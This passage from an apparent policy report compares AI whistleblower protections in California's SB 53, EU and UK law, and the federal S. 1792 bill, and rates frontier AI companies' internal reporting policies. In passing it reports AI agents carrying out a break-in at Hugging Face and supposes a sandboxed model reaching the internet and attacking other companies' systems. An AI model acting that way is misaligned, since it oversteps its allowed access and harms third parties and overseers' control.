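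SB 53 specifies fewer remedies than the federal bill. It expressly lets courts award attorney's fees and grant temporary orders, such as one to stop a dismissal while the case continues, but it does not set out reinstatement or multiplied back pay. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* draws the same contrast and describes the federal bill as the one that resembles other well-regarded retaliation laws.

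Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. The narrower law can be defended because risk staff are best placed to judge a catastrophic danger, and because companies can comply more easily with a rule when they know whom it covers. Legislators also had a political reason for caution, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding AI safety bill, the year before.

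The argument about expertise is the weaker of the two, because whistleblowers often contribute mainly facts rather than judgements. A server engineer can know that nobody connected the monitoring software without knowing what an unmonitored model might do. Excluding her from protection does little to prevent false alarms, because the "reasonable cause" test already screens out unfounded warnings.

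### Europe's broader duties

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also protects reports of lawbreaking, but EU law regulates AI companies much more broadly. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. An employee who thinks her company is ignoring a serious risk may therefore be reporting an illegal act in Europe, while the same conduct would be lawful in most of the United States.

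The directive covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and may report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. They can report inside the company or go directly to an authority (the EU's AI Office has an online tool for this). If a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was not a response to the report. Contracts cannot waive these rights.

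European law also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go to the press if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not address the breach. This resembles the letter's fourth principle, but sets a deadline, while the letter does not define when a process has "failed".

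These rights do little for most frontier AI staff, because the national laws that put the directive into effect mainly help people who work in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but if she were fired for it, a European court would have little power to give her job back. It is also uncertain how far the AI Act applies to a research model that a company uses only internally and never sells in Europe.

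British law may matter more to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if the employer has broken no law. The Act can also protect disclosures to the press, under stricter conditions, and it makes a contract void to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. If the two DeepMind signatories of the letter worked in Britain, the law therefore protected a wider range of warnings from them than from their Californian colleagues.

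### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any role at any business, not just frontier developers.

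A worker could report what she reasonably believes to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first covers a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The lapse need not break a law or endanger the public. Saunders's warning to the Senate about OpenAI's access controls would fit this category well.

Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part is the bill's main advance because it protects warnings about lawful conduct and sets no minimum number of deaths.

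The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" may limit that advance. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, which no comparable statute requires. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to a cosmetic measure as proof that it had responded.

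This slightly overstates the burden, since the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred, even if a court later decides that the company's response was adequate. But the wording causes a different problem for early warnings. On the day an engineer discovers a danger, her managers have not yet had a chance to respond, so on a strict reading no failure has occurred that she could report. A court might well avoid such an odd result. Deleting the phrase would remove the doubt. If the phrase was meant to encourage companies to fix problems, deleting it would do little to weaken that incentive, because a company that fixes a danger leaves little for anyone to report.

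The bill would protect workers who report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member of Congress. Like California's law, it would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The burden of proof comes from the aviation whistleblower law and works the same way as SB 53's. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case with the same test, the Supreme Court held that employees need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

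Employees could miss the bill's first deadline. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit as six years, but that is the bill's limit for lawsuits. Employees must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill applies the aviation law's procedures to that complaint, including a 90-day deadline. If the bill is read literally, an engineer who took a year to find a lawyer might never reach court.

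An employee who won her case under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Someone who earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in back pay. She could not sign away these rights in a contract, and the company could not force her into arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of the courts and usually out of public view. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

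### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer who maintains a frontier AI company's model-testing computers finds a flaw in a sandbox that could let a model reach the internet and break into other companies' systems. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and she knows of no law against using a flawed sandbox. Her manager tells her the test will start on schedule. She reports the flaw to a government agency, and the company fires her.

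The table applies each law as if she worked where it is in force. It also assumes that Congress has passed S. 1792.

| Law | Must the company have broken a law? | Would it protect her? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Yes | Probably not | Whether the company broke a promise in its SB 53 framework |
| SB 53 | No | Probably not | Whether she counts as risk staff, and whether she feared a catastrophe |
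| New York and Illinois general statutes | No | Possibly | Whether a cyberattack endangers public health or safety |
| US securities law | Yes | Probably not | Whether the company misled investors about its testing |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Possibly | Whether the AI Act's duties cover this model and test |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | No | Possibly | Whether anyone's health or safety was likely to be in danger |
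| S. 1792 | No | Probably | Whether the danger concerns public safety or national security |

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is hard to meet. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion. Even an engineer who had predicted that attack exactly would probably not have described a catastrophic risk. To meet the threshold, she would have needed to argue that a model capable of the attack could do something much worse.

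S. 1792 would give her a better claim, since she identified a specific flaw in a test and her manager has already declined to act. Sayidali and colleagues use much the same example to show why the bill is needed. Her claim could still fail, because a break-in at a private company does not obviously endanger the public. It would be stronger if the company's customers included hospitals or the government.

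Small changes to the facts would matter as much as which law applies. If the company's published framework promised a secure sandbox for such tests, California's general statute would probably protect her. If she posted her findings online instead of telling an agency, probably none of the American laws in the table would help her, however serious the danger.

### What the bill would leave out

S. 1792 would help employees defend themselves after they speak, but it would not punish a company for making them sign a contract that frightens them into silence. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this. They propose a ban like the SEC's, which would make the agreement itself an offence. SB 53 already contains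 a version of this ban for covered employees, so on this point the federal bill would do less than California law already does.

The bill also covers only people a company pays. Outside researchers do much of the serious testing of frontier models, often under a partnership between their own organisation and the developer. They might see that a developer reported its results selectively, but they are not its employees or contractors. The developer can still cut off their access to its models, which may end the research. The definition could be awkward to apply to METR's investigators, who accepted free use of models from OpenAI, because a court would have to decide whether that counted as compensation for work.

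Gitau and colleagues would extend S. 1792 to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the history of Sarbanes-Oxley. Two senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. If Congress drafts S. 1792 as narrowly as it first drafted Sarbanes-Oxley, the first AI whistleblowers may lose their cases before it amends the law.

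Equity is the bill's most important omission for staff at private AI companies. Double back pay clearly covers salary, but a court might find shares that nobody can freely sell too speculative to value. An employee excluded from a tender offer would have an even harder claim, because the company has taken no shares away. However, the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", and a court could apply that to former staff whom a company bars from selling their shares. Sayidali and colleagues would resolve this by adding one sentence to the bill that names equity clawbacks as retaliation. Kokotajlo estimated that his equity was worth nearly three times the back pay in the example above, so this sentence could matter more than the doubling of back pay.

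Gitau and colleagues list several further changes. They would:

- cover breaches of state laws on AI, since the states have legislated faster than Congress
- protect people who help a whistleblower, or who refuse an order that they reasonably believe is illegal
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise (California already has a similar presumption in its general statute)
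- forbid retaliation through a worker's immigration status
- protect disclosure to the public if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious

AI companies recruit worldwide, so threats to a worker's immigration status can be powerful. A worker on an employer-sponsored visa who loses her job may have only about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. A court that awards her back pay three years later cannot undo that, so Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

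They would also set fines for retaliation of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum is $50 million. The hypothetical company in the deterrence model gained $30 million by skipping a precaution, so $600,000 in back pay would matter little to it. If dismissing the engineer would protect that gain, a $50 million fine would deter the company only if it thought the chance of paying was above 60%. Even a fine this large might therefore not be enough if retaliation is hard to prove.

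### Where the federal proposals stand

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025, and the US Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The next month 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support S. 1792, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate bill was still pending eighteen months later.

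In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extends coverage to contractors, although S. 1792 as introduced already covered independent contractors.

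The amendment's fate depends on negotiations about other subjects. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names total defence spending and possible military action against Iran as the hardest issues in the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late push to add limits on chip exports to China. As of 1 December 2026, Congress had not settled the final text, so it was too early to know whether the whistleblower protections would survive.

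In late September Grassley also asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut for bills that nobody opposes. The request failed, and Legal 500 does not identify an objector. Any single senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its account of another bill, so the failure shows very little about how many senators would vote against S. 1792.

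In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, one of two House proposals that could also affect AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues are less enthusiastic about its whistleblower protections than about Grassley's, and call the draft a step forward only "to an extent". The draft would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

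Even if the draft never mentioned employees, these duties would matter to them. Once federal law requires an incident report, an employee who reveals that her company failed to make one is reporting a crime or a civil violation, and older statutes begin to protect her. In California she could rely on the general statute, which covers breaches of federal law. Voluntary schemes do not have this effect. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks for government reviews before release, but these are voluntary, so a company that declines one has broken no law.

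The same proposals could also remove protection, because they would override some state laws. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan's other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If that voided SB 53's transparency rules, Californian staff could no longer report breaches of them. New federal duties might fill most of that gap, but the effect on SB 53's separate protection for warnings about catastrophic risk is less clear. A court could treat that protection as employment law and leave it in place, or as part of the AI regulation Congress meant to replace.

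States may also be slower to write new protections while the federal government opposes their AI laws. Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. A state House committee passed it without dissent in 2026, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The White House objected to the whole bill, which mainly concerned safety plans and incident reports, so its objection is not evidence that the administration opposes protecting whistleblowers.

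The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Unless the protections become law as part of the defence bill before then, Grassley and his colleagues will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Democratic control need not hurt the bill, which has had Democratic sponsors from the start. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, so the bill's Republican sponsors will still matter.

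Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California could keep the SB 53 protections that go further, including its ban on contracts that silence risk staff.

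## What have AI companies promised their staff?

Where the law does not protect a warning, an AI employee has to rely on her employer's promises. OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy in full and Anthropic has published part of its own. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed that they have policies but not published them.

Even a generous policy may be hard to enforce. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that an internal policy gives staff enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and their employment contracts do not disclaim them.

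### The written policies

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The current *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

OpenAI treats reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. It investigates misconduct, which includes breaking a law or company policy. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days in ordinary circumstances. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The company's Compliance team reviews these concerns with experts, but OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and says it is not a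 formal investigation.

Suppose the engineer whose managers cut a safety test short works at OpenAI. If company policy required the full test and her managers deliberately broke the rule, she can report misconduct. If no policy required it, she can raise only a safety concern, and Compliance may conclude that the managers made a business decision with the right people involved. Warnings about dangers that break no law, the main subject of the right-to-warn letter, therefore go through the weaker process.

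Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of public safety commitments. A separate internal policy covers breaches of the law and other company rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP.

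But something can be dangerous without violating the RSP. In comments on a draft of California's report on frontier AI, LawAI argued that whistleblowers should be protected when they disclose a risk to public safety, even if the risk doesn't violate any company policy. A company can also change its commitments. Version 3.0 of the RSP weakened Anthropic's promise to pause development, so staff who see the company continue in circumstances where it once promised to pause may have no breach to report.

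Much of what is known about the other three companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sends AI companies a questionnaire and publishes the answers. Google's public code of conduct lists channels for concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and its extended workforce. Meta summarises its policy in its code of conduct and was developing a separate procedure for AI risk in mid-2026. xAI says its employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees", though OpenAI has published a policy that is also written for the people who work for it.

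In the table, "apparently" means that the institute gave the company at least eight out of ten on that point, and the answer is inferred from that score.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only for breaches of the RSP | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Are contractors covered? | Yes | Apparently | Yes, by Google's code of conduct | Apparently | Not published |
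| Are former staff covered? | Only in the EU appendix | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently | Not published |
| Who receives reports about AI risk? | Compliance, which may pass them to leadership or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by default | Not published | Planned: a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not published |
| Can staff go to the government? | Yes | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently | For imminent threats to public safety |
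| Can outsiders verify anonymity? | No published check | No published check | Not published | No published check | Not published |
| Has it given up bans on criticism? | Yes, except mutual agreements | Yes, in severance agreements | Not published | No | Not published |
| Does it protect public statements? | Only where EU law does | No known protection | Apparently | No known protection | Not published |

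### Where a report goes

Managers can usually act on a report fastest, because they control the test and can see all the evidence. But they may have made the decision the report concerns. A board can overrule managers, including the chief executive, but directors get most of their information from managers and may not be able to judge a disputed test result. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties if a law gives it something to enforce. Independent experts have no stake in the launch and can judge whether a danger is real, but they cannot order the company to do anything.

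Staff could already complain to managers in 2024, so *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for a process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If an employee reported a test as inadequate only to the board, directors might accept the chief executive's assurance that it was adequate. An expert organisation could tell the directors if that assurance was wrong, and a regulator could act if they still did nothing.

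At OpenAI, a report about AI safety reaches the board only if someone decides to send it there. The compliance team, working with experts, may refer it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. A referral to the advisory group may not settle the matter, because OpenAI's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

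The institute nevertheless gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. AIWI found no such process in the policy, and no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The policy's text supports AIWI's finding. Staff may report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the anonymous line or the security team, but the policy does not list any director.

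Meta's planned procedure more clearly sends reports to management. All of them would end up with the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer is launching a model too early would be complaining to him. She could report anonymously, which might protect her job but would not stop him from ignoring the report.

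OpenAI's promise about outside authorities is stronger. Staff are "always free" to report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress, and don't have to tell the company first. The promise covers engineers who maintain servers as well as the risk staff whom SB 53 clearly protects, although a company promise is weaker than a statute.

OpenAI still strongly encourages staff to report internally first, which can weaken their legal protection. AIWI points to the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, which held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who reports only inside the company and never to the SEC. An employee who suspects securities fraud and follows OpenAI's advice may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

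None of the five companies has published a process for sending anonymous reports to all the recipients the letter named. OpenAI's list of outside authorities contains only government bodies. The institute gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind full marks for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, but protecting these people does less than setting up a way to deliver their reports. By the letter's reasoning, staff should therefore remain free to go to the public, but no company is known to accept that conclusion.

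### What "verifiably anonymous" would require

OpenAI says that it cannot access an anonymous report's metadata to identify the sender, and that Compliance can exchange messages with the sender without learning their name. Anthropic uses an outside platform, which staff can open from a personal device. Anyone who files a report there gets a random password and can log in later to read replies. Both designs are sensible, but employees still have to trust the company's description of them.

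Verification would require an independent specialist to test whether the company could trace a report to the person who made it, and to publish the result. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that any of the nine companies it assessed had its whistleblowing system independently certified.

Even good technology cannot hide what a report's details reveal about its author. If only five people knew that managers had shortened a test, a detailed account of the decision shows that one of those five wrote it. An independent recipient could check the details and pass on a less specific version that more people could have written, but the company would probably need some of those details to fix the problem.

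### Promises about public criticism

The companies have moved furthest on the letter's first principle, on criticism that reveals no secrets. After the dispute over its 2024 exit agreements, OpenAI gave up non-disparagement terms except where both sides agree not to criticise each other. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. Meta still enforces such a term against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. She worked on public policy rather than AI, but an AI researcher who signed a similar agreement would have good reason to worry.

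A company can give up these terms without meeting the third and fourth principles, which would let staff share some confidential information with the public. In the post that introduced its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. It justifies this by citing the technology's importance to US national security. The restriction on trade secrets is fairly close to the letter's position, because the third principle accepted protection for them.

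The larger disagreement is about information that is confidential but of no use to a competitor. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including "media leaks", as misconduct that other staff are expected to report. If the engineer told a journalist about the shortened test after every internal channel had failed, her colleagues would be expected to report her. The EU appendix acknowledges the limited protection that European law gives to disclosures to the media, but OpenAI makes no such promise elsewhere.

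Google DeepMind may go further. The Future of Life Institute gave it ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. OpenAI got five, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI got zero. If Google's terms merit that score, Google DeepMind comes closest to the fourth principle, but the score rests largely on what the company told the institute.

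The questionnaire asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels fail. OpenAI answered "Full", but noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Anyone can see that this answer is too generous by comparing it with OpenAI's published policy, but nobody outside Google can make the same comparison for Google DeepMind.

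### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored each policy on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. It grouped the criteria into five categories and gave a zero wherever it found no information.

| Score out of 10, July 2026 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
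|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring and quality of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means little. The overall score is an average of the five categories, so each of the four points about AI counts twice as much as each of the eight about reporting channels. If all 29 points counted equally, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would all score between 5.8 and 5.9. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which OpenAI's policy explicitly offers. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6.

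xAI's low score may partly reflect its silence, since it did not answer the 2026 questionnaire. But an employee who has to decide whether to trust the company gains nothing from good terms that she cannot find. The near-total failure on monitoring is more informative, because it includes the companies that did answer. Meta earned its two points entirely for training staff.

The institute also assessed how companies treat people who speak up. Its standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. A panel of seven experts then graded governance as a whole, which also covers company structure. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel was independent of the companies, but one member, Stuart Russell, had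 endorsed the right-to-warn letter.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its assessment leaves out OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by AIWI's co-founder Koch and two colleagues (2026), cites the dismissals as a reason to distrust self-regulation.

AIWI has concentrated on getting companies to publish their policies. It launched a campaign on 30 July 2025 with the support of other whistleblowing organisations, according to an announcement by WIN (2025), an international network of such groups. AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes companies that only disclose that they have a policy from those that publish the text, and asks companies to eventually publish evidence of how well their policies work. AIWI credits only OpenAI with publishing its text, apparently because it regards Anthropic's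 policy as partial. It found no AI company that publishes evidence of how well its policy works.

AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's policy in detail and found that the January 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's comments, so the changes cannot all be credited to AIWI. AIWI still objected that staff cannot appeal, that Compliance may not be independent of executives, and that the policy omits several duties under SB 53, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. It praised the new deadlines, but these appear in the section on misconduct and do not clearly apply to AI safety concerns.

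AIWI's research on employees is more limited. It interviewed current and former insiders and ran an anonymous survey, and reports that a large share of the people it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to a whistleblower charity, so the answers don't show how common these fears are.

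### The case for keeping the debate inside

OpenAI argues that normal discussion is often the best way to handle a safety concern, because resolving one is a "high context endeavor". Colleagues know why a test was designed as it was, can look at confidential results and can correct a misunderstanding quickly. A journalist may see only one message from a long discussion. Internal debate also lets an employee raise a worry before she has enough evidence to accuse anyone, and lets managers change their minds without admitting fault in public.

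This argument has some support from other industries, where companies that used their internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits. OpenAI also says its review of a safety concern is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The officials who approved the Challenger launch did not have enough information.

Such a review helps much less if the decision-makers already know about the danger and accept it. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable advice for the many disputes where both sides have a point. But sincere managers can make a terrible decision after a long discussion, and it may take someone outside the company to see the mistake.

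AIWI doubts that internal channels are safe for the people who use them, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI also notes that about three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisations. If most whistleblowers begin internally, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if the two routes are equally risky. Showing that internal reporting is more dangerous would require the share of each group that suffered retaliation, which these figures do not give.

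### What would show that a channel works

The companies' case depends on staff trusting the channel and managers acting on reports, and a company could publish evidence of both. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, their outcomes, the share made anonymously, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later leave.

A single figure is not enough to judge whether a company's channel for reporting AI risks works. Suppose Company A receives two reports in a year and closes both within ten days, while Company B, which is the same size, receives 60 and takes a month on average to close each one. If an anonymous survey finds that 30% of Company A's staff trust the channel, compared with 80% at Company B, Company A's two reports are probably a sign that staff are afraid to speak up, even though its figures make it look safer and more efficient. If Company B also changed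 a test or delayed a launch after 15 of its reports, it has much better evidence that its channel works.

Whether a company resolves a safety report quickly enough depends on how soon the danger could cause harm. OpenAI's agents began their break-in at Hugging Face 14 days after the alert about them on 27 June 2026. An employee who had reported the problem on the day of the alert could have received an update within OpenAI's 30-day limit but after the break-in had begun. Companies should therefore publish how many safety reports they resolved before the relevant test or launch went ahead, as well as their average time to resolution.

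Figures on outcomes are the easiest to manipulate, because a company can record a complaint as resolved when it has only explained why it will do nothing. An outside auditor could read a random sample of closed reports, check whether the promised changes happened, and ask the people who filed the reports whether they agree. The auditor could also check whether those people were more likely than similar colleagues to leave within a year, though departures alone would prove little because researchers in the industry change jobs often.

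A company with only a few reports has a legitimate reason to withhold details that might identify someone, but it could combine several years or publish ranges. It can hardly claim that publication is impractical, since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, and OpenAI has lost no obvious advantage by publishing its own.

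## How can staff warn without leaking secrets or raising false alarms?

An employee's warning could easily reveal trade secrets, which is the companies' best argument against a broad right to warn.

### The case for secrecy

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are among the most valuable things a frontier AI company owns. Anyone who copied them and had enough computing power could run the model. Rivals and foreign governments would also like to know how the company trained the model and how it protects its systems. Nobody can undo the theft of a file. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years.

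Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. If testers discover wording that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the public has an interest in knowing that the safeguards failed, but publishing the wording would give it to anyone who wants such help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

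Leaks may also make colleagues less candid. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's view that its safety teams' access to internal insights requires deep trust, without which collaboration is impossible. An engineer who expects to read her doubts in a newspaper may stop writing them down, and her managers would then learn less about risks. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes legal scholar Mark Lemley's related argument that companies may share more if the law protects their software secrets, because they need to spend less on guarding them.

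A false alarm weakens a company's incentive to take care and makes the next alarm less believable. If an engineer announces that a model has escaped and it turns out she misread a log, reporters may ignore a colleague who finds a real problem a month later.

The argument about candour is the hardest to assess, because punishing leaks can silence people too. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Korbak and OpenAI both have an interest in having their version believed, and nobody has measured whether leaks or the punishment of leaks silences people more.

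Staff can often still warn others by leaving out sensitive details, as companies do when they publish test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise to share evaluations publicly while taking care to "minimize information hazards" and protect commercially sensitive information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise argues that a clear reporting process can serve accountability while limiting the exposure of trade secrets and the misuse of security information.

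### Separating trade secrets from other confidential facts

The third principle of the right-to-warn letter excludes trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defines these as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, weakening the company's competitive advantage. A model's architecture, meaning its internal design, is a clear example. The progress of the company's safety work is usually confidential too, but much less useful to a rival. Saunders gives the example of a company that encourages staff to post publicly once a month about how its safety systems are coming along, "warts and all". He considers it bad practice if the company then quietly reprimands anyone whose post is negative.

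This distinction protects the company's competitive advantage while letting staff disclose most facts about how its managers behave. But a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or an unfixed flaw in the company's security, would not help a rival build anything. They are probably not trade secrets by Saunders's definition, yet nobody should publish them. A sensible rule would therefore also bar staff from disclosing details that could help someone cause harm.

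For whistleblowing under international AI agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest a boundary that is easier to follow. Staff could describe a possible violation at a high level and give the information needed to investigate it, but they could not transfer models, data or code, except through technology that keeps that material confidential. An employee can more easily tell whether she is copying a file than whether a fact has commercial value.

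Some facts are hard to classify under either rule. For example, the share of its computing power that a company gives to safety research reveals a lot about its priorities, but may also help rivals work out how much it has left for building new models. An employee who decides for herself which facts she can disclose has to trust her own judgement and trust that her employer will agree. OpenAI's ban on unauthorised disclosures makes no such distinction, so staff who relied on it today would have no protection unless a law gave them some.

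### Asking a question first

An employee who doesn't know whether a problem is serious can ask outsiders about it without disclosing it, through AIWI's *Third Opinion* service. She sends a question through an anonymous form on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. AIWI's staff help her reword the question so that it contains nothing confidential and could not identify her or her employer, and choose independent experts with her. The experts must agree to keep the question confidential before they see it. AIWI passes on their answers and deletes the exchange after 21 days of inactivity.

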